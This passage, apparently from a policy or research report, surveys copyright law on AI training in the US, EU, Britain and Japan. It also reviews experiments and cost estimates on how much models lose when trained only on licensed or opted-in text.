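The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. A dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, were combined in his court in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, and the question was still pending later that month.

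Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the US government supports OpenAI on fair use, that several briefs attack the market dilution theory, and that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If OpenAI lost and a court awarded the minimum of $750 for each work, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion, or about $34 billion at the per-work price in *Bartz*. But a court could treat many articles as parts of one larger work, which would reduce the total considerably.

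Stein does not have to follow the *Ross* ruling, because New York belongs to a different appeals circuit. He does have to follow the Google Books decision, which helps OpenAI, and a 1994 decision against the oil company Texaco, which helps the publishers. Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its scientists, and the appeals court counted the lost licence fees against it because a workable system for selling such licences already existed. The Copyright Alliance relies on the Texaco case and cites deals such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press and Amazon's with *The New York Times* as evidence of a market for training licences. If Stein accepts this, every licence a developer buys will make it harder for other developers to argue that they don't need one.

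None of the California or Delaware rulings decided whether developers may train on ordinary web pages. Alsup's reasoning about training seems to cover them, since using a public page involves no piracy. Stein rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring robots.txt amounts to breaking a digital lock, which US law prohibits separately from copyright infringement. A US developer that ignores an opt-out takes a legal risk, but no court has yet treated the opt-out itself as decisive.

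### Europe's opt-out

The European Union has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Under Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. Owners of material on the public web must make this reservation machine-readable. Under Article 3, owners cannot opt out of text and data mining by research organisations and cultural institutions for scientific research.

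A developer in the EU may train on a public web page free of charge unless the owner has opted out. It may also buy and scan a book, but a printed notice can be enough to opt out a work that is not online. Penguin Random House began adding such a notice to its books in 2024. Buying and scanning books, which *Bartz* allowed American developers to do, is therefore much less useful in Europe for new books than for old ones.

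Biga argues that an opt-out system works only if everyone can tell when a reservation of rights is valid. German judges have disagreed about this. The nonprofit LAION downloaded a photograph in 2021 while building a dataset of image links and captions, although the picture agency's terms, written in plain English, prohibited automated copying. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that plain English could count as machine-readable. In December 2025 a higher Hamburg court also ruled for LAION and held that the photographer had not shown that software could interpret such terms in 2021.

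Language models can now interpret terms of service easily, so the same test could give the opposite answer for a page downloaded in 2026. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did, so the amount of text that Article 4 makes available depends heavily on whether developers have to read the terms. However, a court might not accept general bans on crawling in those terms as reservations.

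Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models to adopt a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. The Act's preamble says that the opt-out duty applies wherever the training took place, so that a company cannot avoid European opt-outs by training abroad. Lawyers dispute whether this works, because copyright law normally covers only copying within a country's territory. The summary doesn't have to list every work, but it can help a copyright owner find out whether a developer crawled a particular site.

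### Does a trained model contain copies?

A developer that obtained its text lawfully may still be liable for what the model has memorised. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over nine well-known songs. OpenAI's models could reproduce much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not cover these copies, because the exception allows copying for analysis but not permanent storage. The ruling was open to appeal.

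A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images claimed that importing the model into Britain was like importing an illegal copy of its photographs. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the model's parameters did not store the photographs. The two rulings can be reconciled because the courts had different evidence and applied different laws. GEMA had shown that the model in its case reproduced particular songs nearly intact, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures.

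Under the Munich approach, training repeatedly on the same text increases legal risk, because the model becomes more likely to memorise it. A developer that trains on scarce text for 15 epochs therefore takes a greater risk than one that trains on it once. Removing duplicates from the training data and blocking long quotations in the output would reduce the risk, but if the model itself is a copy, an output filter would not prevent the copying.

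### Britain and Japan

British law lets people with lawful access to a work mine it for non-commercial research. Companies have no equivalent exception, so a firm that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence for every protected work, including any it has bought. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Most respondents to the consultation opposed it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

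The Getty case also showed that the British rule may have little effect on the models that people in Britain use. Getty originally sued over the training as well, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. As long as the judgment stands, a company can train a model abroad and offer it to British customers if the model does not store copies of the works.

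Japan is much more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy a work for data analysis or any other purpose that does not involve enjoying its content. The rule covers commercial training and gives owners no general right to opt out. It does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. For example, the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs says a developer must pay for a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also does not protect a developer that trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. The agency has warned developers against knowingly collecting text from pirate sites, although the article does not explicitly require lawful access.

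### The supply under each set of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer that copies text and trains its model in the place listed. Developers can train on public domain works everywhere.

| Place and developer | Free to use | Usable after buying a copy or subscription | Needs a licence | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public web pages, probably | Printed books, under *Bartz* | Text used to build a direct rival to its source, under *Ross* | Pirated copies, under *Bartz* but not *Kadrey* |
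| EU, companies | Public web pages without a valid opt-out | Books and articles without a reservation | Works whose owners have reserved their rights | Pirated copies |
| EU, research organisations | Public web pages, including those with an opt-out | Books and articles | Little, for scientific research | Pirated copies |
| Britain, companies | Openly licensed text | Nothing more, since a purchase does not include training rights | Almost everything else in copyright | Works whose owners refuse a licence |
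| Japan | Most public web pages, including those with an opt-out | Books and articles | Databases that owners sell for analysis | Works copied in order to reproduce their expression |

A single appeal could change the entries for American books and web pages. A subscription contract may prohibit training even where copyright law allows it.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for books. At the assumed $10 a copy, buying one copy of each of the roughly 130 million titles ever published would cost $1.3 billion, less than Anthropic's settlement. Many of those titles are too rare to buy, so a real collection would be much smaller. Even so, a rich American company can acquire millions of copyrighted books without asking the copyright holders, while a British company would have to negotiate with them and a university anywhere would struggle to pay for the books.

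A large company can also choose where to train. It can copy text in Japan or the United States and sell the finished model elsewhere, though the EU's AI Act is meant to apply European opt-outs to training done abroad. A small developer with one office and a grant from its own government usually has to follow the law of its own country.

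## How much worse are models trained only on permitted text?

Every licensing rule excludes some text, but how much this hurts a model depends heavily on the rule. In experiments, leaving out sites that have opted out of AI training barely changes scores on general tests. Training only on openly licensed text lowers small models' scores by a few points and doesn't provide enough text for large ones. There is less evidence on books and newspapers. A study of Norwegian, which has much less text than English, found the clearest gains from including them.

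### Leaving out sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the data compliance gap, the difference that withheld text makes to a model's performance. They trained one model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on a version without opted-out sites, which has 8% fewer tokens. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and only the text differed.

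On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. To see what would happen if more sites opted out, the researchers trained a third model without the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. That model averaged 42.6%.

The filtered model leads by 0.3 points only because of one test, WinoGrande, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the filtered model trails by 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to mean much.

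Some of the tests could hardly have revealed a gap, because both models did little better than guessing. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing scores 20%, and both models scored between 20% and 21%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, both scored 32%. The easier tests are more informative. On a set of simple school science questions, the full model scored 70.0% and the filtered one 69.1%, so any loss there was also small.

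On Pinocchio, a more detailed test of factual knowledge, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims that people had worded to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites contain many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model to recognise false claims. But scores on recent events and political claims, the subjects that newspapers cover most, did not drop even when the team removed all the listed news publishers. The team attributes this to other sites republishing the articles or reporting the same facts. It found copies in the filtered text, but did not test the explanation by removing them too.

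The team also looked for the effect of losing *New York Times* articles, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote about facts in them. The full model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered one 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A filtered model trained on 17 times as many tokens (1.7 trillion) scored 30.2%, so on this weak measure, extra training on other sites' text more than made up for the missing articles. The filtered model was also slightly worse than the full one at picking out the newspaper's original wording from altered versions (48.6% against 50.6%), which is an advantage for a developer worried about copyright claims.

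These experiments provide little evidence about running out of text, because the filtered collection held 4.5 trillion tokens and the main models trained on about 2% of them. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison shows whether the withheld pages were better than the ones that replaced them, and on average they were not.

### Putting the withheld text back at the end

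Training a new model from scratch for every kind of text takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues also used a method that needs less. They trained a model on filtered text until training was almost complete, made several copies, and finished training each copy on slightly different text while lowering the learning rate. Developers often save their best data for this last stage, as the Apertus team did.

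In the longer version of the experiment, the shared model was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, and each copy was then trained on 100 billion more. For one copy, the additional text was all filtered. For the others, it also included pages from sites that had opted out: ten news sites, nine medical sites, or six mathematics and science sites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

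| Text in the last stage | Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | Health and science claims (Pinocchio) | News facts (Reuters-QA) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| With withheld news | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
| With withheld medical pages | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| With withheld mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 | 90.0 |

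Medicine was the only subject where training on pages about that subject made a visible difference to performance in it, and Fan and colleagues conclude that medicine has a real compliance gap. The medical pages came from sites including WebMD, Healthline and the *JAMA* journals.

The evidence for this gap is suggestive at best. All the PubMedQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions, so the 1.6-point gain amounts to eight more correct answers. The 2.4-point gain on health and science claims is more convincing, but adding mathematics pages raised the same score by 1.1 points, which gives a rough indication of the noise. In the shorter, 100-billion-token version of the experiment, adding the medical pages raised one of the two medical scores by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4.

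The withheld medical sites also held far more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. The team added each kind in its natural proportion, so the medical copy probably got seven to ten times as much withheld text as the others. Medicine may therefore stand out because of the amount of text rather than because medical pages are harder to replace. Even so, the medical pages would have made up only about 0.2% of the last stage. If the gain is real, a small amount of specialised text greatly helps a model that lacks it.

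Fan and colleagues warn that the gap might grow with model size, because larger models memorise more of their training data. No one has published the same comparison for a model with tens of billions of parameters. Their models were also too weak for tests of mathematical reasoning. The gap across the Pinocchio categories as a whole shrank with longer training.

### Apertus at full scale

Apertus is the best available evidence on whether a large model can do without opted-out sites. Its team applied the same filter as Fan and colleagues and trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each on 150 times as many tokens as Fan and colleagues used in their main experiment.

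Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Apertus models are the strongest fully open models of their size on multilingual tests. A fully open model is one whose makers publish the training data as well as the parameters. In the abstract, they say only that the models approach the best results in that group. They also report that Apertus outperforms some models of similar size whose makers keep the training data secret.

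Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a competitive open model. It does not show how much worse the filtering made the model, because the team did not train a second Apertus on the unfiltered text. Comparisons with other developers' models can't isolate the filter's effect, because those models differ from Apertus in many other ways. About 40% of the Apertus training text is not in English, which helps on multilingual tests and may hurt on English ones. The team also removed the 5% of web pages that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages. Apertus's more efficient design could also hide a considerable loss from poorer text.

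One of these differences, a training method called Goldfish, concerns copyright directly. It leaves some tokens in a passage out of the loss calculation, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage and cannot easily recite it later. In the team's tests, the models did not recite passages word for word even when the passages had appeared 128 times in training. Goldfish excluded about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 2% of the training signal. A developer can therefore reduce the legal risk of memorisation without giving up the text.

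The opt-out rule also did not cover all the data used to train the finished assistant. After pretraining, the team trained Apertus on answers to several hundred thousand prompts, and Llama and Qwen models wrote many of those answers. The team removed prompts whose licence or source site did not allow the use, but the developers of Llama and Qwen have not published their pretraining data, and Meta trained Llama models on pirated books. Some of the assistant's abilities may therefore come indirectly from text that the pretraining filter would have excluded. Tests of the model before this stage are fairer evidence of how well a model trained only on permitted text performs.

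### How good is openly licensed text?

A developer that uses only openly licensed text loses far more than 8%. After filtering and removing duplicates, Kandpal and colleagues kept 1.8 of the 7.6 terabytes in the Common Pile. At the four bytes per token they used, this is about 460 billion tokens, only 3% of the tokens that Apertus was trained on.

The filtered text is also an odd mixture. Patents make up 36% of it, and computer code another 14%. Ordinary web pages account for 3%, or around 15 billion tokens. The rest includes research papers, Wikipedia, court decisions, old books, parliamentary debates, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

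Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the larger sources to find out which were most useful. A source's size had little to do with its quality. The final mixture, which they call the Comma dataset, included a quarter of the patents once, and most of the research papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange six times. One trillion tokens of training data from this mixture contained only about 315 billion unique tokens.

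The Common Pile paper then compared its dataset with other collections by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each, under equal conditions. Three of the other collections also aim to use only openly licensed text. Common Corpus has roughly 1.9 trillion tokens, about as many as the Common Pile before filtering, but covers more languages. The Open License Corpus is much smaller. KL3M rejects licences that require people to share adapted versions on the same terms, which excludes Wikipedia and leaves mostly government documents.

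| Training text | Openly licensed? | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 26.3 | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 27.5 | 33.8 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | Mostly | 27.0 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| Comma dataset | Yes | 29.5 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | No | 27.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR, lightly filtered web text | No | 27.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
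| FineWeb, carefully filtered web text | No | 29.1 | 48.2 | 43.7 |

(The published averages are one to two points higher than the seven listed scores would give, but the order is the same either way.)

A model trained on the openly licensed Comma dataset scored about as well as one trained on lightly filtered web text and 2.9 points below one trained on FineWeb. That gap is much larger than the one between FineWeb-Edu with and without opted-out sites, and it varies by test. The Comma and FineWeb models were level on school science and exam questions, but the Comma model was 8.3 points behind on HellaSwag and 7.6 behind on a test of everyday physical tasks. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. People rarely attach open licences to such pages, but they also seldom opt out of AI training, so a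 developer that excludes only opted-out sites keeps nearly all of them.

This comparison probably underrates Common Corpus, because all the tests were in English and much of the collection isn't. Kandpal and colleagues also criticise its licensing records, which don't include the licence of every document. Some of its papers come from OpenAlex, a research catalogue that sometimes lists the wrong licence. Common Corpus might well be smaller if its records were stricter. The Open License Corpus includes comments from the technology forum Hacker News, which has no open licence.

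The experiment measured only the quality of the mixture. Training used 28 billion tokens, and even the smaller collections contained more than that, so the scores do not reflect the scarcity of openly licensed text, which is its main weakness.

### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues tested larger amounts of text by training two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared these with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, whose developers did not require open licences. The last column of the table averages nine of the published scores, leaving out the two coding tests.

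| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Average of 11 tests | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| StableLM | 1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| **Comma** | 1 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| **Comma** | 2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
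| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Of the six models trained on a trillion tokens, the first Comma model had the highest average across all 11 tests. Much of that lead came from coding. Programmers publish a great deal of code under open licences, so following the strictest rule does little harm to a model's coding performance. On the nine tests that don't involve coding, Comma dropped to fifth, about a point behind the four models above it. The second Comma model was about a point and a half behind Llama 2 and DeepSeek LLM on the same nine tests.

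Comma's competitors were released in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become much better at selecting web pages. A Comma model would probably do worse against a model of the same size trained on a trillion tokens of FineWeb. The 2.9-point difference in the smaller experiment is a better guide than Comma's near-parity with Llama 1 to how much worse models trained only on permitted text are today.

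Kandpal and colleagues trained the second model on the first model's mixture twice, so it trained on some sources as many as 16 times. It still scored 2.7 points higher than the first model on average, and its MMLU score was 49.8, up from 42.4. They expect a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better. Repetition can therefore make up for part of the shortage.

Repeating openly licensed text cannot close the gap to models like Qwen3 8B, which scored 77.0 on MMLU. Alibaba trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, using about 40 times as much compute as the first Comma model. To train on as many tokens, a developer would have to make 78 passes through the filtered Common Pile. Under the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, those passes would be worth at most 7.4 trillion fresh tokens. Most of Qwen3's lead reflects the amount of training and Alibaba's choice of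 data, not the quality of unlicensed text. But a developer restricted to openly licensed text could not train a model the same way, so for that developer the licensing rule causes a shortage of data.

Machine-written text could increase the supply of permitted text. Kandpal and colleagues left it out because it is unsettled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. One solution would be to have a model like Comma rewrite existing text, but the team did not try this.

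The supply is also growing. About half of the Common Pile, by size, dates from 2020 or later. If that reflects how fast people publish under open licences, the stock doubles in about five years, or grows by some 15% a year, faster than the estimated growth of the web as a whole. At that rate, the filtered collection would still take around 20 years to reach even 8 trillion tokens.

### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

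The strongest evidence that copyrighted text improves a model comes from Norway. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers were going to train on their members' work. The government asked the National Library to find out what that work was worth. The library has digitised nearly all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, so with the publishers' consent it could run an experiment that would be very hard to arrange elsewhere.

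*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained for about 256 billion tokens. One was trained on 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports and works in the public domain. The other's dataset also included books and newspapers that publishers control, for a total of 82 billion words. The model trained on the larger dataset scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions.

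To separate the effects of each kind of text, the team further trained copies of the finished base model on different parts of the publishers' material.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |

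Newspapers helped most for their size. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who found that English models did just as well without the news. The results probably differ because of the amount of other text. In English, the news publishers' sites supplied about 4% of the tokens, and other sites repeated much of what they reported. In Norwegian, the newspapers made up more than a fifth of the base dataset, part of which was in other languages, and they included articles that had never been on the open web.

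Training on fiction lowered the average score, but none of the tests involved creative writing, so they may have understated fiction's value. The model trained on fiction wrote more varied text. De la Rosa and colleagues call for better tests before concluding that fiction has no value for training.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gains in the table. The copies trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, or about 16% longer, and the team did not give another copy the same extra training on the base text. Some of the improvement may come from the longer training, but not all of it can, since the fiction model had the same extra training and got worse.

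The comparison between the two main datasets has a different problem, which is that the extended one had twice as many words. About 16 billion of the additional words did not come from Norwegian publishers. They were mostly text in other languages, which the team added to keep the proportions the same. Because both models trained for the same number of steps, the base model was trained on its text about three times and the extended model about twice. The extended model therefore benefited from more unique text as well as from edited books and articles. The researchers could hardly have separated these two effects by adding more unprotected Norwegian text instead, because so little of it exists.

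Another result suggests that volume mattered more than quality. When De la Rosa and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English text, the publishers' material made very little difference. They offer two explanations. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or its training data may already have included similar copyrighted material. Mistral's developer has not published that data, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. If the first is right, a Norwegian developer could make up for missing books by starting from a model trained in English. Under the second, the developer would only be relying on somebody else's use of copyrighted books.

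The study compares a developer that uses the web without a deal with publishers to one that has a deal. It is therefore also not a strict test of permitted text, since the base dataset included ordinary web pages, most of which are in copyright too. After the results came out, some rights holders objected to the release of certain newspapers in the base dataset. The team removed about a billion words and trained new versions, which performed about as well as before. Removing this small amount of text thus did no measurable harm, even in Norwegian, whereas access to the publishers' entire archive had brought a clear gain.

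### What pirated books add

Commercial developers do not publish how leaving out books affects their models, but outsiders can test whether a model remembers a particular book. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) did this for Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that circulated among developers. They chose 12,916 books, about half of them from Books3, and took up to 100 short passages from each. They hid one name in each passage and asked the model to supply it, without saying which book the passage came from. People who try this without the book at hand get almost nothing right.

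Simply comparing books in Books3 with other books would be misleading, because those in Books3 may be more popular, and other training data contains more about popular books. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year. Books3 contains unusually many books from around 2013 and very few from after 2020, apparently because of when its source library was most active. If publication year affects a model's answers only through Books3, then any improvement in answers about books from the well-covered years is due to Books3.

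| Model | Names correct (%) | Estimated effect of Books3 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +0.1 |

The paper reports an improvement of 21% to 23% for the two OpenAI models. That is correct relative to their low starting point, but the absolute gain is only two or three more names in every hundred.

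In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to calling this an improvement in performance. Earlier researchers had used the same task to detect memorisation, and a model that can supply a name from a novel is not necessarily better at translating, summarising or following instructions. Sag accepts that access to Books3 has a measurable effect on a model, but argues that readers will take the headline figure as the value of pirated books to AI companies. Jia and Nagaraj themselves describe the task as narrow. Sag is right about general ability, because the study cannot show that a model trained without Books3 would be worse at most of the things people use it for.

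The estimates are also an imperfect measure of memory. Books from 2022 and 2023 appeared after or shortly before some of these models finished training, so the models would have seen less about them whether or not Books3 existed. This could make the effect look larger than it is. The effect could also look smaller than it is if a developer trained on Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library. The researchers got the full text of every book from there to write their questions, so that developer could have used both groups of books, and comparing them would then reveal little. This might explain why Llama 70B and Claude scored higher than the OpenAI models but showed smaller effects, since both Meta and Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

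The effect was larger for books with few reader reviews than for well-known ones, and it was negative for the most popular group, which Jia and Nagaraj describe as puzzling. Reviews, summaries and quotations can teach a model about the characters of a famous novel even if the novel itself is not in the training data. For a little-known book, the text may be the only source. If so, a developer that leaves it out will lose details that other text cannot replace, but the study does not show how often anyone would ask for them.

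## Which limit binds, and for which developers?

A shortage of text and restrictions on its use both leave a developer with fewer training tokens, so the Chinchilla formula can be used to compare their effects. The example here is a model like the larger Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

### The same model with less text

With the constants that DeepMind published in 2022, this model's data term is 410.7/(15 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.084. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is 0.032. The table shows how predicted loss changes with the amount of text when the model stays the same size.

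| Training text | Change in loss, 2022 constants | Change in loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much text (30 trillion tokens) | −0.015 | −0.007 |
| No sites that refuse in robots.txt (8% fewer tokens) | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| No sites whose terms of service forbid crawling (about half the tokens) | +0.018 | +0.009 |
| 1 trillion openly licensed tokens, read once | +0.095 | +0.053 |
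| 1 trillion openly licensed tokens, read four times | +0.040 | +0.021 |

The last row uses the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, under which four passes over 1 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens. One trillion is a generous estimate for openly licensed text, since the filtered Common Pile holds less than half that. The corrected constants roughly halve the figures but don't change their order.

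A developer could also make up for missing text by building a larger model. Under the corrected constants, 3.5% more parameters would offset the robots.txt filter, and about 40% more would offset the loss of half the text. A developer making four passes over openly licensed text would need 2.4 times as many parameters. With a single pass, it would need 21 times as many, or 1.5 trillion, and the model would be far more expensive to run. An easier way to offset the robots.txt filter is to train a second time on about 9% of the remaining text. This restores the original token count, and a second reading is worth almost as much as a first.

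Even if text were free, this developer would do better to spend its next dollar on a larger model than on training with more text. Doubling either the tokens or the parameters doubles the training compute, but doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.007, while doubling the parameters lowers it by 0.017. The model already has 214 training tokens per parameter because its developer wanted it to be cheap to run. Text becomes more valuable as models grow. With 15 trillion tokens, a model would need 750 billion parameters to reach Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula understates how much a large model gains from extra text.

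All these figures treat every token alike, so they estimate only how much text a rule removes. Measuring how the loss of particular content affects a model requires experiments. In those experiments, models trained without opted-out sites did almost as well on general tests but may have done worse in medicine, and models trained only on openly licensed text did clearly worse.

### What a token costs

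The best-known price for text comes from the Anthropic settlement, which pays about $3,000 per book, or 2.1 to 2.5 cents per token for a book of 120,000 to 140,000 tokens. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

But the $1.5 billion settlement covers past copying and is not a licence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, Anthropic stated that no commercially released model had been trained on the two pirated collections, although the news report describes them as training data for Claude. If Anthropic is right, the amount reflects the legal risk of keeping pirated files and tells us little about what the books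 were worth as training data.

A licence for the same kind of text can cost even more. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a deal in which Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 per non-fiction book, split evenly between publisher and author. That is about 4 cents per token, and the contract limits how much of a book the model may reproduce.

People could also write new text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) values a dataset at what a developer would have to pay workers to write one of the same size. The estimate is deliberately low because it assumes that people type without stopping to think. At 40 words a minute and an illustrative wage of $10 an hour, a token costs a third of a cent.

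Machine-written text is nearly free by comparison. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives a commercial price of 8 cents per million tokens for the output of an 8-billion-parameter model.

| What the money buys | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Text written by a model with 8 billion parameters | 0.08 |
| Chip time to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | 0.46 |
| Used books at $10 each, before scanning | 70–85 |
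| People typing at $10 an hour | 3,300 |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 21,000–25,000 |
| HarperCollins books licensed to Microsoft | 36,000–42,000 |

The Olmo 3 figure is the $2.75 million of chip time divided by about 6 trillion tokens. The cost of processing a token rises in proportion to a model's active parameters, so a model with a trillion active parameters would need about $14 of chip time per million tokens. Books at the settlement price would still cost about 1,500 times as much as the compute to train on them.

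No developer could pay the settlement price for all its general text, and none would gain by it. A company that spent $500 million a year on books at that price would get 20 to 23 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the Apertus total, and the formula predicts that these would lower its model's loss by about 0.00002. Buying the books makes sense only if they contain something the rest of the training data lacks, or if the buyer wants to avoid a lawsuit.

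### What publishers sell

Most licensing deals are secret, and the reported prices come mainly from journalists. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) lists deals in the news industry. Davies (2026) covers the latest agreements in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. The Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* gives the price of Reddit's deal with Google.

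| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | Press Gazette |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Davies |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Press Gazette |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year | Copyright Alliance |
| Taylor & Francis (academic publisher) | Microsoft | About $10 million | *The Economics of AI Training Data* |

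None of these deals has a published token count, so any price per token is a rough guess. If the newspaper's archive holds 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, Amazon pays 0.2 to 0.25 cents per token for each year of access, about a tenth of the settlement price. Forum posts must be even cheaper. Google would be paying Reddit the settlement price per token only if the site held fewer than 3 billion tokens, the length of about 20,000 books, and almost 20 years of discussions must contain far more.

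These payments also cover uses other than training. The *New York Times* deal lets Amazon train its models on the paper's content and show summaries and excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. *Le Monde*'s deal with the AI search company Perplexity excludes training. It can be hard to tell from press reports what a contract allows. Davies describes Meta's seven deals of December 2025 as a way to bring news into its Llama model, while Press Gazette describes them as a source of real-time content for Meta's assistant.

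Buyers seem to be moving away from training rights. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) summarises the findings of Rob Kelly, a media and AI podcast host who logged the deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the main purpose of roughly 40% to 50%. The rest of the market pays for articles that a model looks up when it answers a question. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo's agreement with the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses many publishers' work together, is also for AI search.

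The shift is weak evidence about the text's value, because a company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay for training rights, however much its models benefit from the text. It does suggest that developers care more about fresh facts than about old prose, since one would expect them to bid for training rights if a lack of those rights were limiting their models.

### Can developers license what they need?

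AI companies have told the US Copyright Office that they cannot license all the works they train on. OpenAI argued that licensing every work is "effectively impossible" because a model needs text as varied and plentiful as the internet provides. Meta argued that licensing would cause chaos for little benefit, because any one work is so insignificant that a fair royalty would be "incredibly small". Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that requiring consent would discourage innovation, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024).

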